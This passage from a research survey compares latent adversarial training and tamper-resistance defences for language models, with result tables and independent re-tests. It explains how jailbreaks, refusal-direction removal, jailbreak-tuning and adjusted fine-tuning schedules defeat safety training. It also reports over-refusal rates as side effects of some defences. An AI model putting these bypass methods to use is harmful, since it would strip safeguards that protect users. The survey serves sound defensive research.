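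Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak all moved activations roughly against r. When they restored the component along r̂ to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks almost entirely stopped working. This is good evidence that the direction matters to how these attacks succeed. Their further claim, that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, has less support because they compared it with 99 random directions, which are usually far weaker than the worst one.

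They also tested the LAT version of Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three automated judges. The last column is for attacks that removed the refusal direction directly.

| Llama-3-8B | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
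| Refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |

In this outside test, LAT lowered PAIR's success rate by about a third relative to the original model, compared with nearly two thirds in the test by Sheshadri and colleagues. The two tests used different requests and judges. No method was best against every jailbreak, and none greatly reduced the success of human-written jailbreaks, which already rarely worked. The comparison between methods isn't fully controlled, because the LAT model was trained on different data from the others.

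The three methods make different assumptions about where refusal is represented in a model. CAT treats a jailbreak as a change to the input and assumes that small shifts in the embeddings can substitute for changes in wording. It assumes nothing about the inner layers. LAT assumes that small changes at a few middle layers can produce the internal states behind harmful replies, and it searches for the direction of those changes. ReFAT assumes that the direction is already known and is the same for all requests.

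After LAT, Llama-3 still depended on this direction, since removing it produced harmful replies to 45.0% of requests. ReFAT reduced that dependence, as expected, because it trains the model with the direction removed. But some GCG prompts still succeeded against the ReFAT model, often by getting it to use Italian or informal dialect. Yu and colleagues had calculated the direction from ordinary English requests, so it may not capture harmfulness as well in other kinds of language.

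### Do the training prompts cover enough?

Models trained with these methods can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a stronger inner search would not solve this. The search finds bad perturbations around each training prompt, but a few hundred or thousand prompts leave out most of the ways people phrase requests. *MixAT* (2025) had already combined embedding perturbations with attacks in actual text.

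Hu and colleagues generate the missing prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text given the rest. They give it a harmful reply and have it write 1,000 prompts that might have led to it. They keep the 16 most effective prompts for each kind of harm, 1,600 in total, and apply CAT to them. They also prove that the resulting estimate of the model's average worst-case loss is off by at most 2Mκ, where M is the largest possible loss and κ measures how much the generated prompts differ from real ones. The bound is useful only if κ is small, which is hard to check for unseen jailbreaks.

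They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. A different group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), later found a smaller advantage in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They trained three models with each method and attacked them in seven ways. The table gives StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer. "Code" is CodeChameleon, which hides the request in a programming task, and "other" is the average over the remaining six attacks.

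| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, code | Llama-3-8B, other | Llama-3-8B, code | Mistral-7B, other | Mistral-7B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.305 | 0.233 | 0.146 | 0.223 | 0.550 | 0.259 |
| Targeted LAT | 0.086 | 0.199 | 0.045 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.228 |
| ReFAT | 0.072 | 0.189 | 0.052 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.223 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.042 | 0.190 | 0.092 | 0.214 |
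| Target-free LAT | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.089 |

Targeted LAT lowered the average score on the six other attacks by about 70% to 80%, but the score on the code-based attack by only 12% to 15%. Its gains did carry over to requests in other languages. Some of the robustness came with more caution in general. Llama-3 refused 10% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests without LAT, 38% with targeted LAT, and 20% with target-free LAT.

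Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the inner loop, which finds only one perturbation at a time and usually produces plain compliance. Target-free LAT instead learns many directions v_1, …, v_K at once, with K = 512 in their main ablation, and uses no harmful replies to do so. It adds each direction at an early layer and measures the average shift c_k that this causes at a deeper layer across a batch of harmful requests. The inner loop then maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is the sum of the singular values of the matrix they form:

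$$\max_{v_1, \ldots, v_K} \big\|[c_1, \ldots, c_K]\big\|_* \;\le\; \max_{v_1, \ldots, v_K} \sum_k \|c_k\|$$

The nuclear norm is higher when the shifts are large and point in different directions. Two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones reach 2. A shift also has to be consistent across requests, or it would average out. After this search, some directions made the model answer in code, some in another language and some in the voice of a character. The outer step trains the model to refuse under all of these directions.

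In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as all 512, and both did better than a single targeted direction. This supports the idea that variety matters more than the number of perturbations. But Chen and colleagues were testing their own method, and other groups have yet to repeat the comparison.

### Training on character traits instead of harms

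All the methods so far train on harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (LPA; Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) instead applies LAT to 66 short statements about character, taken from sources based on personality psychology. The model learns to agree with the 45 that express conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the 21 that express malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. The inner loop perturbs the activations to produce the opposite answer.

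Le and colleagues reason that a language model can take on many personas and that jailbreaks bring out undesirable ones. If training makes a considerate persona hard to dislodge, the model may refuse harmful requests without having seen any in training. On Llama-3-8B, LPA lowered the success rate of direct requests from 17% to 5%, GCG from 27% to 0%, PAIR from 25% to 3%, and TAP, which searches through a tree of rewritten prompts, from 26% to 6%. LAT did about as well or slightly better. When Le and colleagues trained the model to give the opposite answers, TAP succeeded 38% of the time, so the effect depends on the content of the statements as well as the perturbation.

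On six other sets of harmful requests, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Le and colleagues present this as a sign that LPA generalises better than training on specific harms, but they compare the LPA model only with the original model, not with one trained with LAT. The training also included some hints about refusal, since the system prompt for the Llama-3 version told the model that it could decline any question incompatible with its values and gave it a sentence for doing so.

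The training helped much less on Llama-2-7B, where it lowered GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%. The Llama-3 version also refused 97.3% of harmless requests that sound harmful, nearly as many as the LAT version (99.6%). Much of its apparent ability to recognize harmful requests may therefore be a general tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study by an overlapping group, gives stronger evidence. They applied LPA to Qwen3-8B and repeated the training eight times. They perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a limit of ε = 6, and alternated 16 attack steps with 4 weight updates. By default, they used only the negative statements. They added no loss to preserve ordinary behaviour, and instead stopped after 30 rounds, when general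 ability began to decline.

Direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak then almost never succeeded. GCG and AutoPrompt had full access to the trained model, so they could adapt to the defence. The model refused 66% of the harmless but alarming requests, while the original refused 53% and a similarly robust LAT model refused 99%. A general tendency to refuse can explain less of the gain here than on Llama-3. With the same settings on Llama-3-8B, LPA again lowered attack success, though LAT was slightly better against some attacks.

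### Larger models and reasoning models

Qwen2.5-14B is the largest model in any of these experiments, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a way to train on activations with less compute, which could help with larger models, but its experiments cover classifiers, not models that write open-ended replies.

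None of the experiments uses a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that such models become considerably less safe once they start to reason. It trains their activations to encode the risk before the reasoning begins, but uses a safety classifier instead of adversarial perturbations. Targeted LAT perturbs only the activations on the prompt and trains the model to refuse immediately afterwards. A reasoning model has many more chances to shift towards complying before it answers, so the results on ordinary chat models may not carry over.

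## How can a model be trained against fine-tuning that has not happened yet?

Latent adversarial training defends a model against prompts, but someone who can fine-tune the model can remove its refusals with a few steps of training on harmful examples. Ten steps were enough for Qwen in the safety-basin experiments. A developer who has released the weights cannot stop this or repair the safeguard afterward because, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, nobody can "unrelease" a model.

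Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service keep more control because they run the training themselves on data the customer uploads. They can screen that data, but some harmful examples will get through, and adding protection during fine-tuning makes every customer's job more expensive. Both kinds of developer would therefore like to harden the model once, in advance. They have to do this without knowing what data, length or settings the later fine-tuning will use. The available methods differ mainly in how closely they imitate that fine-tuning.

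Most of the experiments imitate the commercial fine-tuning service. Researchers fine-tune a model on an ordinary task, mix in some harmful examples, and then send it harmful requests it has not seen. The harmful score is the percentage of replies that a moderation model flags. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B ordinary refusal training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews to classify. Its harmful score was 1.3% with no harmful examples, 33.7% with 100, and 61.7% with 200. In both runs with harmful examples, the model still classified about 93% of reviews correctly, so the damage did not show in its performance on the customer's task.

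### Resisting shifts in the activations

Vaccine, the earliest of these methods, trains the model to tolerate one effect of fine-tuning rather than simulating fine-tuning itself. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations on its original refusal examples. When the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples, the activations moved further and the harmful score rose. The researchers called this movement "harmful embedding drift" and concluded that it causes the loss of refusals, although the two could also be separate results of the same change in the weights.

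Changing a layer's weights changes its output, so a model that keeps refusing when its activations are perturbed should also keep refusing after some changes to its weights.

During refusal training, Vaccine adds a perturbation to the output of every layer. If g_l is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the activations of layer l, and the model has L layers, the perturbation is

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|(g_1, \ldots, g_L)\|}$$

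Vaccine applies SAM's one-step search to activations. The layers share a single radius ρ, so those with larger gradients receive larger perturbations. Unlike targeted LAT, Vaccine needs no examples of harmful replies.

In the main experiment on Llama-2-7B, the average harmful score was 53.2% after ordinary refusal training and 46.4% after Vaccine. Much of this difference was present even when the fine-tuning data were entirely harmless (48.6% and 42.4%). Making 5% of the data harmful raised the ordinary model's score by 4.0 points and the Vaccine model's by 0.4. Making 20% harmful raised them by 11.4 and 14.2 points. Vaccine therefore seems to protect against small amounts of harmful data but not large amounts.

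The direction of the perturbation mattered. One setting of random noise left a harmful score of 56.0% and lowered accuracy on film reviews to 73.8%. With a perturbation along the gradient, the harmful score was 49.0% and accuracy was 93.6%.

Perturbing every layer may be counterproductive. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, perturbed only the first layers of a 32-layer model and varied how many. With about 20 layers the harmful score was 14.6%, and with all 32 it was 23.75%. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful examples, which suggested a way to choose layers without trying every combination. Their method, T-Vaccine, picks a few layers at random for each update, with probabilities proportional to the size of these gradients:

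$$p_l = \frac{\|g_l^{\text{harm}}\|}{\sum_k \|g_k^{\text{harm}}\|}$$

T-Vaccine perturbs and trains the chosen layers and freezes the rest, which also saves memory. Liu and colleagues report harmful scores up to 8.2 points below Vaccine's. T-Vaccine differs from Vaccine both in which layers it perturbs and in which it trains, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from perturbing different layers.

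Vulnerability-aware alignment perturbs the weights instead, and takes account of the fact that fine-tuning does not erase all refusals equally. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, found that many of the refusal examples that a model forgot during one kind of fine-tuning were the same ones it forgot during another. They ran a trial round of harmful fine-tuning to divide the refusal examples into a vulnerable and a resistant group. Training then draws more often on whichever group currently has the higher loss, and applies a SAM perturbation computed for that group:

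$$f_i(\theta) = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$$

Here ℓ_i is the refusal loss on group i and ε_i is the weight perturbation that most raises it. The value of λ grows from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to refuse and then to refuse under perturbation. After fine-tuning on film reviews with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.9% for ordinary refusal training, 26.4% for a version of the method without groups, and 20.0% for the full method. Using groups to decide which examples to protect therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over ordinary refusal training.

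### Simulating one harmful step

Vaccine and vulnerability-aware alignment look for the change that most damages refusals on safe training data. An attacker does something slightly different, which is to train the model to produce harmful replies. Booster simulates one step of that training. If f is the refusal loss and h is the loss on harmful replies, its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

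The bracket measures how much the harmful loss falls when the attacker takes one step of length α. Booster penalizes this fall, regardless of how high the loss was before the step. With λ = 5, a model whose harmful loss falls from 3.0 to 2.2 has a penalty of 4.0. A model whose harmful loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 has a penalty of only 0.5, even though it gives harmful replies a higher probability to begin with. In experiments, the harmful loss started lower after Booster than after ordinary refusal training, but it fell much more slowly during fine-tuning.

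For a small step, the bracket is approximately α‖∇h‖, so Booster is close to a gradient penalty on the harmful loss. Like SAM, Booster leaves out second derivatives, and the resulting update is the earlier example of perturbation as a training signal.

On Llama-2-7B with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, Booster lowered the harmful score from 33.7% to 8.3% when 10% of the data were harmful, and from 61.7% to 25.5% when 20% were. It also lowered the score on Gemma-2-9B (from 64.3% to 11.2%) and Qwen2-7B (from 25.5% to 1.6%). But longer fine-tuning weakened the protection. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, the score reached 50.9%, compared with 75.3% without Booster. One would expect this from a method that flattens the harmful loss only near the starting weights.

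The protection also depended on the customer's task. When the harmless part of the data consisted of general instructions, Booster lowered the score only from 40.7% to 36.7%. In all these tests, the harmful fine-tuning examples were different from those used in Booster's training but came from the same collection. An attacker with a different kind of harmful data might do better.

Booster is sensitive to its settings. A step of length 0.1 gave a harmful score of 8.3%, while a step of 0.5 gave 72.4%, far worse than no defence. Fifty harmful training examples brought the score down to 5.1%, but 20 left it at 54.0%.

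*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives almost the same penalty by seeking weights around which the harmful loss is flat, and adjusts λ at every update. This lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0% in a test with mathematics problems and 20% harmful data. Booster reached 9.1% in the same test, so adjusting λ did not help on its own.

A second change in Antibody addresses something Booster leaves out. Booster limits how quickly the model learns harmful replies, but it never checks that the model would still refuse after the simulated step. Antibody adds the loss on generic refusals at the weights θ − ρ∇h/‖∇h‖, where the harmful step has already taken place. It also changes the customer's fine-tuning by giving each example a weight that depends on the ratio

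$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)}$$

The model usually gives a refusal a relatively high probability when the prompt x is harmful, so harmful examples tend to have a low r and therefore little influence. Weighting examples this way lowered the score from 13.0% to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.2%. A company that runs the fine-tuning can use both methods. A developer who releases the model's weights can't make others weight their examples this way. Nguyen and colleagues did not report how well the refusal term works alone.

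### Simulating a whole attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the method of Tamirisa and colleagues. It simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning instead of one. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The function attack(θ) returns the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. The tamper-resistance loss 𝓛_TR is low if the safeguard still works at those weights, and the retain loss is low if the original model remains useful. For dangerous knowledge, training proceeds as follows:

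1. Before any attack, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard. TAR's version trains the model to turn its activations on hazardous text into fixed random vectors, one for each token.
2. The developer then picks an attack from a prepared set and runs it on a copy of the model for 64 steps. For biosecurity the set has six attacks, which combine two learning rates with three choices of data. One choice begins with harmless text and switches to hazardous text partway through.
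3. At regular points along the attack, for example every fourth step, the developer measures the tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attack did not use. A single run therefore stands in for many attacks of different lengths.
4. The gradients from those points go back to the original weights, and the developer discards the attacked copy.
5. The developer adds the gradient of the retain loss, updates the original weights, and starts again with a new attack. The main experiments repeat this 750 times.

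The fourth step relies on an approximation. The attacked weights are θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is everything the attacker changed. An exact gradient would have to follow how a small change in θ alters Δ through all 64 steps, which is far too expensive. TAR treats Δ as a constant, so that

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \Delta(\theta)) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

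Suppose the attack moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.47, and the gradient computed at 0.47 gives an update of +0.01. TAR adds that 0.01 to the original weight, which becomes 0.51. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient because it passes through the attack unchanged. SAM makes the same approximation for its single-step attack.

The retain loss trains the model on ordinary text prediction with harmless data. It also penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on those data and the activations of a frozen earlier copy.

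### Why maximum entropy held up for longer

An attacker who wants to restore dangerous knowledge minimises cross-entropy, the standard text-prediction loss, on hazardous text. Earlier work on smaller models defended against this by maximising the same loss at the attacked weights, but this approach went wrong in two ways for large language models.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training that maximises it can diverge. When Huang, Hu and colleagues tried a similar loss while developing Booster, their model collapsed into repeating a single word. Tamirisa and colleagues found another problem even when they capped the loss. The model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, but the loss soon fell as the attack continued.

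TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. For Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the maximum is log 128,000, or about 11.8. Training with this loss eventually defeated the simulated attacker at all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy mainly because it worked, and they describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, not just raising its starting point. Entropy likely works better than cross-entropy because a model can have high cross-entropy while being confident in the wrong tokens, and a few training steps may be enough to redirect that confidence. If entropy is still high after an attack, the attacker's training has not made the model confident in any tokens.

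The effect lasted well beyond the 64 steps simulated in training. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the cross-entropy on hazardous biology text never fell below 7, meaning the model typically gave the correct token a probability of less than one in a thousand. An existing unlearning method lost its protection within 20 steps. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps up to 64 kept the cross-entropy high for longer.

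That result depended partly on the order of the data used in the attack. When the researchers repeated the attack with five different orders, the loss stayed high for about 500 steps each time, but after that the outcome varied. They had missed this in their first release because an error in the data-loading software made the test attacks reuse orders from training. They corrected the error after an outside group reported the variation.

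### What TAR withstood

The main experiments protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct against attackers who wanted to restore knowledge of biological, chemical or computer security. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The post-attack figures are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemical and computer security. Most attacks ran for 500 steps.

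| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

This effect is much larger than SAM's effect on unlearning, though it came with a loss of about ten points in general knowledge. The averages may still make TAR look more robust than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not used. Only two of the 26 biosecurity attacks were parameter-efficient, so this weakness has little effect on the average. Twenty of the 26 also fine-tuned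 on the same collection of biology text as some of the simulated attacks.

Another experiment shows that the protection depends strongly on the attacks chosen for training. An early version of TAR didn't simulate attackers who mix harmless and hazardous text, and such attacks brought the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions back to 58.7%. After the researchers added these attacks to the training set, that accuracy was 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can evidently patch a weakness once they know about it, but only in models they haven't yet released.

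The two phases of training have different effects, as the biosecurity results show.

| Training | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard hides the knowledge, and the simulated attacks make it hard to restore. In the third row, fine-tuning on hazardous text made the model worse at the questions. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that when an attack failed to restore the dangerous knowledge, the model usually lost much of its other knowledge. TAR's resistance therefore comes partly from the model breaking down when it is fine-tuned on hazardous text. This is acceptable if it affects only attackers, but an honest user whose data happen to include some hazardous biology could end up with a damaged model. Harmless fine-tuning still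 worked in the case the researchers tried, where training on economics raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and left the biosecurity score at 30.1%.

TAR did much less for refusals, and it made the model easier to jailbreak before any tampering. Here the simulated attacker fine-tunes on harmful replies, and the tamper-resistance loss is a DPO loss computed at the attacked weights, with refusals as the preferred answers. Averaged over five real attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the attacked TAR model and 72.5% against the attacked original, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the original.

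It is unclear why refusals were so much harder to protect. By the end of training, the model preferred refusals almost perfectly throughout the simulated attacks, so the training itself succeeded. But the protection largely failed to carry over to the real attacks, which used a different set of harmful conversations. Tamirisa and colleagues note that, unlike the entropy loss, the DPO loss doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat. Refusals may also be inherently harder to protect, because a model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge it needs to comply, so an attacker has less to restore.

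### A second network as the attacker

Simulating 64 steps of fine-tuning for every update is slow, and the straight-through gradient ignores how changing the model would change the attack. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulation with a second neural network that learns to produce the result of an attack directly.

The second network takes as input the activations that a harmful prompt produces in a layer of the model, and generates a harmful change to that layer's weights. To keep the output small enough to generate, it represents the change as the product of two thin matrices, the low-rank form common in parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A full 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has almost 17 million entries, while a rank-16 change needs only two 4,096 by 16 matrices, with about 131,000 entries in total.

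Training alternates between two phases. In the attacker's phase, the model stays fixed while the second network learns to generate changes that make the model prefer harmful replies. In the defender's phase, the second network stays fixed while the model learns to prefer refusals with the harmful change in place. The defender minimises a simplified DPO loss that leaves out the frozen copy, and the attacker maximises the same loss. AntiDote trains the model on ordinary tasks separately, with the harmful change removed, so that the two aims interfere less.

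This attacker adapts as the model improves, unlike TAR's fixed set of attacks. But it doesn't imitate fine-tuning very closely. It can generate a new weight change for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning produces one change that has to work for all prompts. It also produces only low-rank changes, while someone who has the weights can change them in any way.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on data that were 20% harmful. The average harmful score was 38.6% after ordinary refusal training, 32.2% after Vaccine, 29.0% after TAR, 9.6% after Booster and 7.4% after AntiDote. Booster, which simulates one step, achieved most of AntiDote's improvement over refusal training and did far better than TAR, which simulates 64. Booster scored slightly better than AntiDote on one of the ten models. It also scored better when the fine-tuning task was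 school mathematics, with 6.5% against AntiDote's 8.8%.

Sanyal and colleagues also tried 52 other attacks, including jailbreak prompts and changes to activations. AntiDote had low harmful scores against most of them. Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote when the attacker presented a request as hypothetical or hid it among harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues think such prompts produce activations that look normal, so a defence that relies on unusual activations works less well against them.

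### How much the results depend on the test

Several of these groups used Vaccine and Booster as baselines, so their results can be set side by side. The table gives average harmful scores after fine-tuning.

| Tested by | Fine-tuning | Ordinary refusal training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (Booster) | Low-rank, 10% harmful | 30.0% | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Low-rank, 20% harmful | 33.6% | 40.9% | 19.0% |
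| Sanyal and colleagues | Ten models, 20% harmful | 38.6% | 32.2% | 9.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | All weights, 10% harmful | 34.5% | 31.3% | 34.8% |

In each of these tests, the testers' own method had the lowest average score. Vaccine helped a little in three tests and did harm in the fourth. Booster helped a great deal in three, but gave no benefit when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights to represent the worst case. Vulnerability-aware alignment scored 24.8% in that test. Chen and colleagues also used three times the learning rate of the original Booster experiments, so it is unclear whether the higher learning rate or fine-tuning all the weights removed Booster's protection, though an attacker who has the weights can do both.

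## Do tamper-resistant models withstand independent tests?

Outside researchers have broken most of the tamper-resistant models they have tested, often by slightly changing attacks the developers had already tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first posted in December 2024. They attacked the models the developers had released, using only fine-tuning, which the developers had claimed both defences could resist.

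They chose the biosecurity version of TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a Llama-2-7B chat model trained this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

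### Small changes to the attack

Fine-tuning normally shuffles the training examples, so two runs of the same attack differ slightly. The original test code for RepNoise left shuffling off and always picked the model's most likely next token, so each attack had only one possible result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

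They reran three of TAR's original attacks in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's most successful attempt out of five raised accuracy above 60%, compared with about 70% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not misreported their results. But an attacker can repeat a failed attack, so the most successful of several runs measures the danger better than any single run.

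The attacks on both models also became more consistent and generally more successful when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' fine-tuning code with a widely used public library. The RepNoise code had trained the attacked model to predict the prompts and filler tokens as well as the harmful answers, which may have weakened the attack. About three quarters of the RepNoise test examples also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so the original results were weak evidence of how it would respond to new questions.

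TAR was especially sensitive to the learning rate. One of the original attacks on TAR gradually raised the learning rate over 30 warm-up steps and then held it constant, and it sometimes failed. With 100 warm-up steps and a gradual decrease afterwards, the attack reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Qi and colleagues examined the loss curves to find out why. In the original attacks, the first few gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. With the longer warm-up, the loss fell smoothly towards zero. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. If so, TAR's protection depends partly on fine-tuning being unstable at the start, which an attacker can prevent by changing a few settings.

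Even the format of the questions could change the result. The standard test gives the model a bare multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters. The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored about 25% on this test, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers find the answer in the full reply. The model then scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

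### What TAR's developers changed

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem with the chat format to the instruction data they had used to preserve ordinary ability, which contained a significant amount of the biology that the model was supposed to lose. After they cleaned the data and trained a new model, the chat format no longer raised its score. Qi and colleagues confirmed this improvement but found the new model overly cautious about harmless biology questions. They also found that TAR made the model answer some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

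Tamirisa and colleagues also corrected the data-shuffling error described earlier. They originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in their revised paper they claim resistance only to hundreds of steps, and most of the attacks they report there stop at 500. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. However, in their note explaining the corrections, Tamirisa and colleagues don't discuss the longer warm-up, which also worked against the new model.

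Other defences have also done worse in later tests than originally claimed. According to Hossain and colleagues, Stephen Casper and co-authors' 2025 review of research on open-weight models found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. The best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

### Searching for the worst case

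Qi and colleagues searched two defences for weaknesses by hand. Hossain and colleagues automated the search in TamperBench and applied it to 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained and released by the developers of a different defence.

TamperBench includes nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on 1,350 harmful examples: one updates all the weights, one trains a low-rank addition to them, one uses examples in French, and three, called jailbreak-tuning, attach a fixed phrase or framing to every example. Two more fine-tune on harmless text from books, to represent accidental damage. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and searches for prompt embeddings that lead to harmful replies.

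Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each model and attack, and reported the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's ability only slightly. A program chose later settings based on the results of earlier trials, and the fine-tuning could last from 16 to 1,024 steps. They used fixed settings from earlier work only for the embedding attack, because it took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run.

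Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. For 14 of the 21 models, the most damaging attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning that presents each harmful request as educational and trains the model to begin its reply with a warning. This attack averaged 0.84, but plain fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82, so an attacker hardly needs a special technique.

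Larger undefended models were no safer. In a smaller search with low-rank fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B reached 0.86 and 0.93. Hossain and colleagues did not test defended models of that size.

Most of the five released defences gave no protection against malicious tampering. After tampering, the models trained with LAT, ReFAT and representation rerouting refused about as rarely as the undefended model, which refused 10% of requests. This is unsurprising for LAT and ReFAT, which their developers designed mainly to resist jailbreak prompts.

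TAR did better, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88, and it still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the judge. With a second automated judge, TAR averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

Some of TAR's advantage may come from the model being less capable rather than safer. Even before the attacks, the TAR model did far worse than the undefended one on MMLU-Pro, and StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing replies. Small models show the same effect. Under malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful replies were less specific and less convincing.

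In the February 2026 version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence. Triplet trains a model to give similar activations to all harmful prompts, which should prevent it from answering them in detail. In the revised version, published in August, they call this defence CRL and report that it made no difference under malicious attacks, where the average was 0.85 with or without it. It helped somewhat after harmless fine-tuning, where the average was 0.26 with the defence and 0.35 without.

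### Retraining the defences

A released model might happen to resist tampering less well than others made with the same method. Hossain and colleagues therefore applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings the developers recommended for models of this size. They tested all 21 resulting models with the same search.

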